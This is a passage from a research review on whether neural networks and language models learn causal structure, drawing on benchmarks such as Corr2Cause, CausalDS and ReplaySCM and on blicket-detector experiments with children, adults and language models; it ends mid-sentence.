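The models learned individual mechanisms, such as what sets off the alarm, which is all the simplest predictions require. They also handled changes in how often events occurred, if training had included some examples of the change. But they did poorly at combining mechanisms into unseen chains, handling new kinds of scenario and applying knowledge from one task to a related one. A model that predicts events well may therefore still fail on questions of association or intervention about the same world. According to the study, the models had stored local causal information without forming an accurate model of the whole.

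Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network may have done better because it was trained on tens of thousands of systems built from the same parts. The 1,000 systems without counterfactual answers combined familiar coefficients in new ways, and the training data included records of each system.

Training can also teach a network to combine causal links. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, a 67-million-parameter transformer learned from many short examples of a single rule: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. It then identified causes in longer chains and branching graphs it had not seen, and matched or outperformed GPT-4 on these tasks. However, it learned to reason from causal links it was given, which is easier than finding those links in records of what happened.

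### When observational records override interventional ones

The small models that Xun trained and questioned with mixed records often got the direction of an effect backwards. But those comparisons involved separately trained models, so differences in training could have caused the errors. Xun therefore took the model trained on mixed records and changed only the evidence given with each question. The table shows its answers in 37 worlds when that evidence was four interventional records and a varying number of observational ones.

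| Observational records | Right direction | No clear direction | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

One observational record did little harm. Two mostly made the model unsure, and four often made it follow the misleading correlation. The model had thus learned in training to use interventions, but it gave them less weight as the conflicting evidence grew. Increasing the interventional records from two to four did not help while the observational ones remained.

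The content of the observational records mattered as well as their presence. When Xun replaced the values in the four observational records with zeros across 33 worlds, right answers rose from 16 to 25 and backwards answers fell from 9 to 1. Substituting records from a different world had an intermediate effect.

Xun suggests that the model's tendency was reasonable given its training. Most pairs of variables in the training worlds were not confounded, so inferring causes from correlations usually gave the right answer. The same may be true of a large collection of demonstrations that contains a few informative experiments and many recordings of ordinary behaviour.

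The problem persisted in a model with 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as many. When it received mixed records, it got the direction backwards in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for an equally large model that received only interventional records. But the interventional-only model gave no clear direction in 33 of its 50 worlds, so it had not learned to use interventions well either.

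The best result for the small models came from one that received only interventional records and was right in 41 of 50 worlds. But raising the first quantity always raised the second in those worlds and in training, so a model could be right by always predicting a positive effect. Xun weakens this result with another test, on small causal graphs from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. The same model predicted a positive effect in 24 of 27 worlds where the effect was negative.

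Xun then retrained the models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. On worlds of the same kind, the model that received only interventional records estimated effects at about 74% of their true size and with the right sign, so it had learned to infer the direction of an effect from the records. The model that received mixed records still detected almost no effect. On the CLadder graphs, both models remained biased towards positive answers, so correcting the training data had fixed the problem only in conditions like those in training.

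### Causal graphs from forecasting models

Most of these networks learned from interventions. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, make the bolder claim that a transformer trained only to forecast observational data also learns what causes what. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a transformer to predict the next value of several quantities, such as hourly weather readings, from the recent values of all of them.
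2. Trace each prediction back through the network to estimate how sensitive it is to each past value.
3. Average these sensitivities over the data, and count the largest few for each quantity as its causes.

The theorem behind the method concerns the exact probabilities that a perfect forecaster would give. Under its assumptions, the value of quantity j from ℓ steps ago is a direct cause of quantity i now if and only if

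E[ (∂ log p(x_{i,t} | past) / ∂x_{j,t−ℓ})² ] > 0

There is an arrow from j to i if changing j's past value, with all other past values held fixed, would change the forecast for i. This resembles Granger's test but covers the whole range of possible outcomes, whereas the classical test covers only the average.

The theorem makes four main assumptions. Causes must act at least one time step before their effects. The network's input must go back far enough to include every direct cause. No hidden variable may create a link between a quantity and something that does not cause it. The data must be faithful to the graph, as the PC algorithm also requires.

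These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of causal inference. Time order determines the direction of every arrow, so the network never has to work out which of two related quantities is the cause. The confounders are measured, so they can be held fixed. The network only has to learn which past values help the forecast. Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits the probabilities could do this, so the theorem does not depend on any special property of transformers.

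Like Granger's test, the method would count a barometer needle as a cause of storms if the data didn't include air pressure. In the simulations, the transformers' graphs contained more false links as the number of hidden variables grew. Wang and colleagues improved the results by passing the graphs to a separate algorithm designed for hidden variables. Effects within a single time step caused similar errors and needed a similar fix. The transformers generally recovered the true graph at least as well as older methods, with the clearest advantage when there were many variables, long delays or changing conditions. In simple linear systems, the older methods could do well with less data.

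Demonstrations often violate these assumptions. An expert may know something the camera did not record, or may react within a single frame. The recordings may also be unfaithful to the graph, as they were in MountainCar.

Text poses a further difficulty because the order of words need not follow the order of events. In "the alarm rang because there was smoke", the effect comes first. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from a sequence of words or symbols if the usual causal assumptions hold and the sequence has a time order. They also found that transformers trained on artificial sequences learned the independences that these algorithms need. But this causal model describes how earlier symbols influence later ones, not the causes that the text is about.

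Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, kept the two apart by shuffling the symbols in each short sequence. Each sequence contained one symbol for a cause and one for each of its two effects. They used three sets of symbols. For one set, they never trained the network to predict the cause after it had seen both effects, so it had to carry this skill over from the other two sets.

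The right prediction follows from Bayes' rule. If each effect matches its cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect gives an 80% chance of guessing the cause correctly. Two effects that agree raise this to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, while two that disagree lower it to 50%. Networks with only 4,051 parameters learned to combine the evidence roughly this way. Their error on predictions they were not trained on was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. When the researchers edited the networks' internal estimate of the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

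With the order shuffled, however, the networks could not learn which symbol stood for the cause. The fork Y₁←X→Y₂ and the chain Y₁→X→Y₂ are Markov equivalent, so both could have produced the same sequences. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge theoretical limits on what such data can reveal. The networks learned that Y₁ and Y₂ are related only through X, which is enough to predict a missing symbol but not the effect of setting Y₁ from outside.

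## Tests of language models' causal reasoning

Researchers who train networks on artificial data know exactly what that data contains. Commercial language models are trained on textbooks, scientific papers and web pages, including many published test questions with their answers. A model that answers a causal question correctly may therefore have worked out the answer or recalled it from training, and many tests cannot distinguish between the two. A single score may also combine results from two different tasks, reasoning about a known causal system and discovering an unknown one.

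### Recall, rules and discovery

**Recalling known causal facts.** In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) asked models questions such as whether a change in altitude causes a change in temperature or the other way round. The question contains no measurements, so a model has to rely on what it has read.

**Applying causal rules to a stated graph.** *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both. The model has to identify which measured variables a researcher must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer that the effect cannot be determined. It cannot be determined here because, although the subsidy is an instrument, like the pharmacy's shortages at the clinic,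 a researcher cannot assume from the story that the farmers who respond to it are typical of the rest.

**Inferring structure from new data.** *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reproduces a question from the benchmark Corr2Cause. Four variables, A to D, all correlate with one another, but B and D become independent once A is known, and so do C and D. The model must decide whether it follows that A and B have a common effect. It doesn't, because the statements fit a graph in which A and B both cause C, but also one in which A and C both cause B. The letters don't stand for anything, so a model can't answer from memory.

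### Early results

Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified which variable causes the other in 97% of pairs like altitude and temperature, a much higher share than the best algorithms that analyse measurements. They also found that GPT-4 could reproduce parts of the test's data file from memory.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) proposes how language models could answer causal questions correctly without causal inference. Text contains many sentences that state causal facts, and a model trained to predict text learns the correlations between them. It can reproduce these correlations to answer that altitude affects temperature, without any model of how altitude does this. But this doesn't show that every right answer arises that way. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network, for example, answered counterfactual questions whose answers were not in its training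 text. Recall can also be enough for acting, since someone who remembers that mountains are cold knows to pack a coat.

CLadder, which Jin, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether models can apply causal rules. Each question describes a small graph and supplies the necessary probabilities. GPT-4 answered 62% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and 70% when its prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. The questions also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a calculation error rather than a causal one.

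On Corr2Cause, GPT-4 did little better than chance. About 85% of the correct answers are "no", so researchers report the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims it finds. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists F1 scores of 29.1 for GPT-4 and 20.4 for random guessing. Models trained on the benchmark's own examples scored far higher, but only on the original wording. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the score of RoBERTa, a small language model, from 94.7 to 55.5. Renaming the variables lowered a fine-tuned GPT-3's score from 85.5 to 47.0. Renaming a variable doesn't change what the correlations imply, so these models had relied on wording patterns that went with the right answers, much as a driving model trained by imitation relies on the brake light.

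### Stories that contradict common knowledge

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models answer causal questions from a story or from general knowledge. They used language models to help write roughly 2,500 short stories, each based on a known causal graph. In one, a woman's stressful job makes her lose sleep, losing sleep makes her happier, and being happier sharpens her thinking. A model that follows the story should answer that the job increased her happiness, while one that relies on general knowledge will say that it did not.

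GPT-4o did well when a story agreed with common knowledge and poorly when it didn't. It also tended to treat events mentioned earlier as causes, so its accuracy fell when a story mentioned effects first, for example by opening with a charity fundraiser and then explaining that a wine tasting had made it possible. Three graduate students recovered the right causal order in over 98% of a sample of 150 stories, which suggests the stories were clear.

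GPT-4o's errors on the reversed stories did not come from misunderstanding the text. Yamin and colleagues asked it to write out the whole causal graph, then used a program to read the answer off that graph. Accuracy on the reversed stories was about 50% better with this method and matched accuracy on the other stories. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o answered from the story and its own graph together.

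These models date from 2024. In 2026, Leban and colleagues tested twelve newer models on CausalDS, and all of them recovered the causal graph from a story almost perfectly. But the stories were not designed to contradict common knowledge, so this result does not show that newer models have stopped relying on what they remember instead of what they read.

### Deciding whether the data can answer

In CausalDS, a model receives a story and tabular data, and can write and run code. The benchmark generates new causal systems, which reduces the chance that a model has seen the answer. The table shows how often some of the models were right on tasks with a single correct answer, averaged over three runs.

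| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

The realistic exam has only about 34 such tasks, so small differences in score mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower there partly because safety refusals count as failures. For the hard exam, the researchers had removed stories that triggered a refusal.

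The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could answer a question when they could not. Models usually made this error because the story contained an instrument. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. A system that has to act needs to recognize when the records don't determine an effect, because that should prompt it to run an experiment.

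The models were also overconfident about their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was in about the right place but too narrow.

### Writing down a causal model from recorded interventions

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a harder test of causal discovery. Each problem is a small system of on/off variables governed by hidden rules, such as "Y is on exactly when R is off". The model is given tables of results from several interventions and has to write a rule for every variable. A program then runs these rules under new interventions. The model passes only if its rules reproduce both the tables it was given and all of the new results.

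The interventions come with the problem, so this is passive learning from interventional data. Other researchers, such as Cooper and Velasquez (2026) in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, have trained language models to choose interventions. The next table shows pass rates for the two language models that did best when the order of the variables was hidden, and for a conventional program that uses statistics to propose graphs and then searches for rules that fit.

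| What the problem reveals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full causal order of the variables | 34.4% | 29.2% | 59.6% |
| Rough causal order | 41.0% | 24.0% | 62.0% |
| No order | 29.2% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| No order, and not which variables lack causes | 2.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% |

When no order was given, GPT-5.4 found most of the causal links, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it got every link right in only 28% of its answers. Even a low error rate per link makes a fully correct answer much less likely. For example, a model that got each of ten links right 90% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

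The language models' difficulty was in finding rules that fit the data, not a lack of evidence. In one version, Batzoglou kept adding recorded interventions until extensive searches found no rival set of rules that fitted the data. Any answer that fitted those tables also predicted every new intervention correctly, yet the models still did worse when the order was hidden. They had to answer without running code, and a model that could write its own search program might do much better.

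Performance also improved greatly when Batzoglou gave the language models a correct causal model and asked for a different one that fitted the same data, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 95% of these problems and GPT-5.4 solved 84%. Language models can thus be good at modifying a causal model and proposing a test to distinguish two causal models, even though they often fail to find the first one from data.

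### The kernel obstruction theorem

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the failures on Corr2Cause come from the way language models learn. Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning, prompting with examples, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They treat a model trained in any of these ways as a kernel predictor, which scores an answer using a fixed measure of similarity between texts. The score is

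s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩

where z is a question with an answer, φ(z) is a fixed list of its features, and w is a list of learned weights whose overall size is at most B. If the similarity between the right answer and a wrong one is at least 1 − δ, then

s(right) − s(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

where κ limits the size of the feature lists. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the difference is at most 1.41 when δ = 0.01 and at most 0.14 when δ = 0.0001. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the descriptions get longer while the part that distinguishes two graphs stays short. A model would then need ever larger weights to prefer the right answer.

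The bound depends on the features staying fixed. They stay approximately fixed when training barely changes a network's weights (lazy training). But networks can also learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that this might remove the obstruction.

The argument also uses nothing specific to causation. The two answers count as similar because they follow the same long question and differ only in their last few words. The same is true of "yes" and "no" when a language model is asked whether a long passage mentions a dog, which models answer easily. Since the argument implies that they could not, it cannot explain why causal questions are hard.

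Their main illustration also contains an error. It gives the chain V₁→V₂→V₃ and the fork V₁←V₂→V₃ the same description but labels them as not Markov equivalent. The two graphs are equivalent, as the barometer example showed, so no method could distinguish them using observational data alone. They also could not require opposite answers on Corr2Cause, which counts a claim as true only if it holds in every graph that fits the description.

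Roy and Parbhoo's remedy is a program that keeps a list of candidate graphs and queries a language model with questions such as "Does V₃ change under do(V₁ = v)?" After each answer, the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with it. Nobody actually intervenes on V₁. The language model answers from the same description of correlations, so the program gains no new evidence about the system. If the description fits both the chain and the fork, the model's answer can only be a guess. The proof that the program finds the right graph assumes that the model's answers are right more than half the time. With the experiments' eight candidates and 10% error rate, the formula guarantees only a 20% chance of success after one question.

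The program raised GLM-5.1's score on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above that of a model fine-tuned on the benchmark. Keeping track of candidates outside the language model therefore seems to help, but better prompts also help. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar got 66.3 from OpenAI's o3-mini by describing the PC algorithm in a single prompt, and 83.8 by giving it the algorithm's steps one at a time.

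Roy and Parbhoo also report that fine-tuning fails on graphs of 21 to 24 variables, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa was right 35.1% of the time. They say the answer to every question in this larger test is "no", but their data table lists up to 46% positive cases. If every answer was "no", always answering "no" would score 100%, and the test would mainly measure how often a model rejects claims.

### Imitation and innovation

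*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people have already discovered. Children learn from others too, but they also look for the truth about the world by forming causal theories and testing them. On this view, a model trained on human text can become very good at transmitting knowledge without being able to add to it.

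In one of their tests, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models were good at saying which objects go together but generally worse than people at choosing the useful one, though GPT-4 came fairly close. In related work, Kosoy and colleagues used a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Young children worked out the rule by trying objects, while language models that received descriptions of such trials often failed to.

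The paper's subtitle qualifies its claim with "(Yet)", and newer models have weakened that claim. Batzoglou's program generated the systems in ReplaySCM, so models could not have learned their rules from text. GPT-5.4 recovered a complete working set of rules in 29% of the problems where the order was hidden. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had a causal model to start from, it reliably proposed interventions that separate two causal models, which is also part of what Yiu and colleagues credit to children. The teapot question has become a poor test because later models may have been trained on the paper.

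These results do not show that imitation alone can produce innovation, however, because the newer models did not learn by imitation alone.

### Which models learned only by prediction

All of these models first learned to predict text. RoBERTa and the fine-tuned GPT-3 then learned from labelled examples, which is also a form of imitation. GPT-4 had further training by reinforcement learning, with people's ratings of its answers as the reward. The leading models in CausalDS and ReplaySCM also had reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This training is active in the sense that the model tries answers and gets feedback on them, but the model does not intervene on the system that the question describes.

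Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's figures for Corr2Cause include models of each kind.

| Model | Training after text prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Example answers | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | Example answers, then human ratings | 29.1 |
| BART | Labelled sentence pairs | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 64.6 |
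| o3-mini | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 66.3 |

The last three also had a prompt that spelled out the PC algorithm, so the jump from GPT-4 to o3-mini does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by training an existing Llama model to imitate R1's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning at that stage. It did worse than R1, but R1 is also almost ten times as large.

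### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

In a controlled comparison, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model in different ways on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to the summary in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), supervised training tended to make models memorize the training data, while reinforcement learning helped them with unfamiliar versions of the tasks.

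*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on causal questions. Each question gave a complete causal model of ten on/off variables and asked for a probability, so the task was to apply rules. Models were trained on one level of Pearl's hierarchy and tested on another. Reinforcement learning transferred better between levels in models with 7 billion parameters or more, but not in those with 3 billion. The small models had rarely reached a right answer by working step by step, so they earned little reward for doing so and learned to guess.

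However, the supervised models in the main comparison learned to state the answer without written reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model with no extra training, when prompted to reason in writing, beat the supervised version of the same model on questions about association and intervention. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from written reasoning, which a model can also learn by imitation.

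In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training the supervised models on a stronger model's written reasoning. Their questions use short programs with a hidden number r. For example, when x is above 15, one program returns x + r if r is below 5 and r × x if r is 5 or more. When x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. The model is told that the program returned 23 with x = 20 and is asked what it would have returned with x = 10. The first result shows that r was 3, so the answer is −7.

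Supervised training improved performance by about 40% on programs like those in the training data but reduced it on programs with unfamiliar structures, such as loops. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unfamiliar programs to between 1.5 and 2 times the original model's and also helped with word problems in ordinary language. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison on tasks that require finding the best explanation for a set of facts. Reinforcement learning did better than imitating written reasoning on all held-out tasks for one model and on 9 of 11 for another.

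Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such comparisons can underestimate supervised training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on graduate-level science questions. The model scored 44.1% before training and 46.8% after one pass through 20,480 solutions. When it was instead trained for the same number of steps on eight passes through 2,500 solutions, it scored 59.9%. Performance on unfamiliar tasks often fell early in training and recovered later, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training did not generalize.

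Ren and colleagues also found that poor solutions made models worse at most tasks, and that weaker models copied the length of the reasoning without its useful habits, such as checking a step and going back. Vashishtha and colleagues' supervised models had at most 7 billion parameters, so model weakness may explain part of their result. But Ren and colleagues did not test causal questions, and their models also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

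*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning generalized from scarce or unreliable rewards only if the model had suitable earlier training, and that models that otherwise failed needed supervised training on written reasoning.

Ren and colleagues trained their models on solutions from Qwen3-32B, which had learned partly by reinforcement, and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. Their models learned passively from the successful attempts of a model that had practised. Selecting those attempts required knowing their outcomes, which ordinary demonstrations often leave out.

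## Experiments comparing watching with choosing one's own tests

A learner that chooses its own tests can benefit in two ways. It can get better data, because it can test whatever it is still unsure about. It may also make better use of the same data, for instance because it remembers what each test was meant to settle. A system trained on demonstrations can get the first benefit from recordings of another learner's well-chosen tests, but it can't get the second, because it didn't choose the tests itself.

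To isolate the benefit of better data, researchers keep the learner the same and change only who or what picks the tests. To isolate the benefit of using data better, they show one participant, called a yoked control, exactly the tests another participant chose and their results. Many studies make neither comparison. Some compare a learner that experiments with one that has only observational data, and others test only learners that experiment.

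### The blicket detector

Many of these experiments use a blicket detector, a machine that the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel described in 2000. It lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on top, and the learner has to find out which objects are blickets. One blicket is enough under the either-object rule (psychologists say "disjunctive"), but two must be on the machine at once under the both-objects rule ("conjunctive").

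Suppose there are four objects, A to D. Any set of them could be the blickets, which gives 16 possibilities, and each set could go with either rule, so the learner starts with 32 hypotheses. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measure what a test teaches by how far it shortens this list:

information gained = log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

A test that halves the list gives one bit, and getting from 32 hypotheses to one takes five bits.

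If the learner puts A on the machine alone, 9 of the 32 hypotheses predict that it will light up. In 8 of them, A is a blicket and any one blicket is enough. In the other, the machine needs all its blickets, and A is the only blicket. This count assumes that the two hypotheses with no blickets predict no light. A light gives log₂(32/9), or 1.8 bits, while no light leaves 23 hypotheses and gives only 0.5 bits. Putting A and B on together is a better first test because it divides the hypotheses 15 to 17, which gives about one bit either way.

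The both-objects rule takes longer to discover. Suppose A and B are the blickets and the learner tests each object alone. Under the either-object rule, A and B light the machine while C and D don't. Only one hypothesis fits these results, so the learner has gained all five bits in four tests. Under the both-objects rule, the machine stays dark in all four tests and 13 hypotheses remain, so the learner has gained only 1.3 bits.

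An expert who already knows the answer would have no reason to run most of these tests. If the expert put A and B on the machine whenever the machine was needed, the first demonstration would leave a watcher with 15 hypotheses, and the next 99 would rule out none of them.

### Children's own experiments

Young children experiment more when the evidence they have seen is ambiguous. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes a study in which Schulz and Bonawitz showed preschoolers a toy box with two levers. Some children saw someone turn both levers at once, which made two objects pop out, so they could not tell which lever did what. Others saw evidence that settled the question. *Inferring Unseen Causes* summarizes this line of work as showing that four-year-olds with ambiguous information kept exploring the same toy instead of moving on to a new one. Cook, Goodman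 and Schulz (2011) likewise found that preschoolers test hypotheses in spontaneous play when the evidence is ambiguous.

Children can also recognize which test would settle a question. *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes an experiment in which children aged four to six saw two interlocking gears spin together. Either both gears worked, or gear A worked and was pushing gear B, which was broken. The informative test was to try gear B alone, since gear A would spin by itself in both cases. Children of this age tended to choose informative tests.

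Samiei and colleagues cite work, including a 2007 study by Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, as evidence that children learn more effectively when they can design their own tests. The fact that a learner chooses a good test doesn't show that choosing helps it learn.

Watching can also make children better experimenters. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 four- and five-year-olds test an on-screen blicket detector with three objects for as long as they liked. Every child first watched a video of two other machines. For some children, the video showed that one machine followed the either-object rule and the other followed the both-objects rule. For the rest, the video left the rules unclear.

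Among the children who had seen both rules, 71% ran enough tests to determine which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Those who had seen both rules tried about 5.4 different combinations on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. The video used different machines and objects, so the children could not have copied the answer, but they had learned from it what kinds of rule to look for.

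The children did not always use the evidence they had collected. Those who had seen both rules were clearly better at naming the blickets only when the machine followed the either-object rule.

The children were also inefficient. They ran about twelve tests, whereas a program limited to the two rules that picks its tests optimally needs an average of about four or slightly fewer. They repeated combinations, and about two thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children were checking possibilities outside the program's two rules, such as a machine that depends on order or works only some of the time. Many of these checks would be sensible in a real kitchen or workshop.

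### Cloned and reinforcement-trained agents

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, gave neural networks a simplified version of the task. An agent could test the three objects and then start a quiz about which ones were blickets. It gained 1 point for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one, so a perfect score was 3 and guessing would earn about 0.

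Behavioural cloning scored between −0.16 and 0.22, no better than guessing. It had little chance of doing well, because the recordings came from agents that acted at random or explored too little. The clone was also a simple network that chose each action from its current observation alone, so it could not combine the results of several tests. Lampinen and colleagues' agents, which learned by imitation to experiment, had a memory and a competent experimenter to copy.

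The researchers also trained a decision transformer, which imitates recorded sequences but takes the reward into account. It scored 0.16 when trained on data from random actions. When the random policy had to run five tests before the quiz, the score rose to 2.06, and with fifteen tests it reached 2.37. The tests were still random, so the improvement came from having more evidence. Training on recordings of agents trained by reinforcement learning gave scores below 1 because those agents often went to the quiz too early.

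The reinforcement-trained agents chose their own tests over as many as 120,000 practice episodes. Those with memory learned to solve the machines they practised on but did poorly on machines held out of training, so practice at choosing tests didn't teach them a general way to experiment. However, the task has only a handful of possible machines, which Kosoy and colleagues acknowledge may be too few to learn from.

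These two studies don't show that children learn better because they choose their own tests. The children in the first study already had several years of experience with objects and machines, and neither study included a yoked group that watched the tests other children chose.

### Adults who chose, watched or proposed

Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults online and gave them a machine with four objects. They called the objects that worked "nexioms" to keep participants from drawing on anything they might have read about blickets. One group could test any combination and decide when to stop. Each person in a second group watched the tests and results of one member of the first. All participants then said which objects were nexioms and chose between the two rules.

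In a follow-up experiment, people in a third group proposed tests, but each saw the results of a matched first-group member's tests instead of their own. The table shows the outcome under the both-objects rule, with 51 people in each group.

| Group | Found exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their tests and saw the results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
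| Proposed tests, saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

Guessing yes or no for each object would find the right set one time in 16 (about 6%), and guessing the rule would be right half the time.

Each watcher had the same evidence as a partner in the other group, so the gap between the first two rows reflects better use of the data. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 24 percentage points with groups of this size. The people who chose also did best under the either-object rule, but that task was easier and all the groups did better.

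Several things could explain this gap. People may pay more attention when they are in control, or remember results better when they have predicted them. Also, although yoking gives both people the same data, the tests suited the chooser's questions and not necessarily the watcher's. A watcher who suspected object C could not ask to see it tested, and the demonstration ended when the chooser felt sure.

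Only some of these explanations would apply to a neural network. A network doesn't lose interest, and it can train on the same recorded results thousands of times. But like the watcher, it can't run a test that is missing from the recording.

The third group's poor result is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests helps little unless people see what those tests do. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the mismatch between proposals and results confused people. If they linked another person's results to their own proposals, they were learning from false data, which would explain why they did worse than people who had planned nothing.

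The experiment also bears on an older finding that adults are worse than preschoolers at discovering both-objects rules. Samiei and colleagues attribute the adults' difficulty to the fact that people in the earlier experiments could only watch. But those people also saw limited evidence, so they lacked both benefits of choosing, and the yoked comparison accounts for only one of them.

People who chose their own tests ran an average of 9.6 under the both-objects rule and 6.4 under the either-object rule. The 34 people who identified the objects and the both-objects rule averaged 11.2 tests, so many of those who failed had probably stopped too soon. If so, the people who watched their tests would also have seen too little evidence.

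### Language models on the same machine

Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose tests on a text version of the machine, with 24 trials under each rule. The table shows how often the models found both the objects and the rule.

| Who chose the tests | Both-objects rule | Either-object rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
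| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

Under the both-objects rule, GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and the adults 67%. The paper still describes the models as generally below the "top" humans, but that comparison means little because the researchers defined the top humans as people who had found the full answer.

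When GPT-5 succeeded under this rule, it ran about 10 tests, roughly as many as the successful adults. DeepSeek-reasoner never failed under the either-object rule but failed two thirds of the time under the other, so how well a model experiments can depend on the kind of cause it is testing for.

No model in the paper's experiments learned by watching someone else's interventions, so the experiments cannot support the paper's claim that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own. GPT-5 might have done just as well, or better, from a transcript of someone else's interventions.

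An earlier paper, *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), found that Google's language model LaMDA was largely unable to follow the evidence in blicket tasks. It proposed that such learning may require the learner to explore the real world on its own initiative, and that language alone may not be enough. GPT-5's success shows that exploration in text can be enough for a blicket machine this simple, but not whether GPT-5 needed to do the exploring itself.

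### The bias towards single causes

Older models had already shown the gap between the two rules. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on a text version of the blicket detector. The models reliably discovered either-object rules but struggled with both-objects rules. This bias appeared across model families and sizes, and several standard prompting methods did not remove it. Adults show a similar bias, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned it from human writing.

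A model can fail at this task because it picks uninformative tests or because it draws the wrong conclusion from good ones. To tell these apart, GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models the same recorded tests, so that differences in test choice could not affect the results. They report that models struggled with both-objects rules even when the evidence for them was at least as strong as for either-object rules, a problem that better data alone would not fix.

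The evidence about the models' choices is less clear. The models tried fewer combinations when the machine followed the either-object rule, whereas children explored about equally under both rules. GX-Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias affects exploration. But an unbiased tester would also stop sooner under the either-object rule, because fewer tests would settle the question. The optimal programs in the study with children stopped sooner under that rule, as did the adults in Samiei and colleagues' study.

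The proposed remedy makes the model consider hypotheses that it would otherwise neglect. It works as follows:

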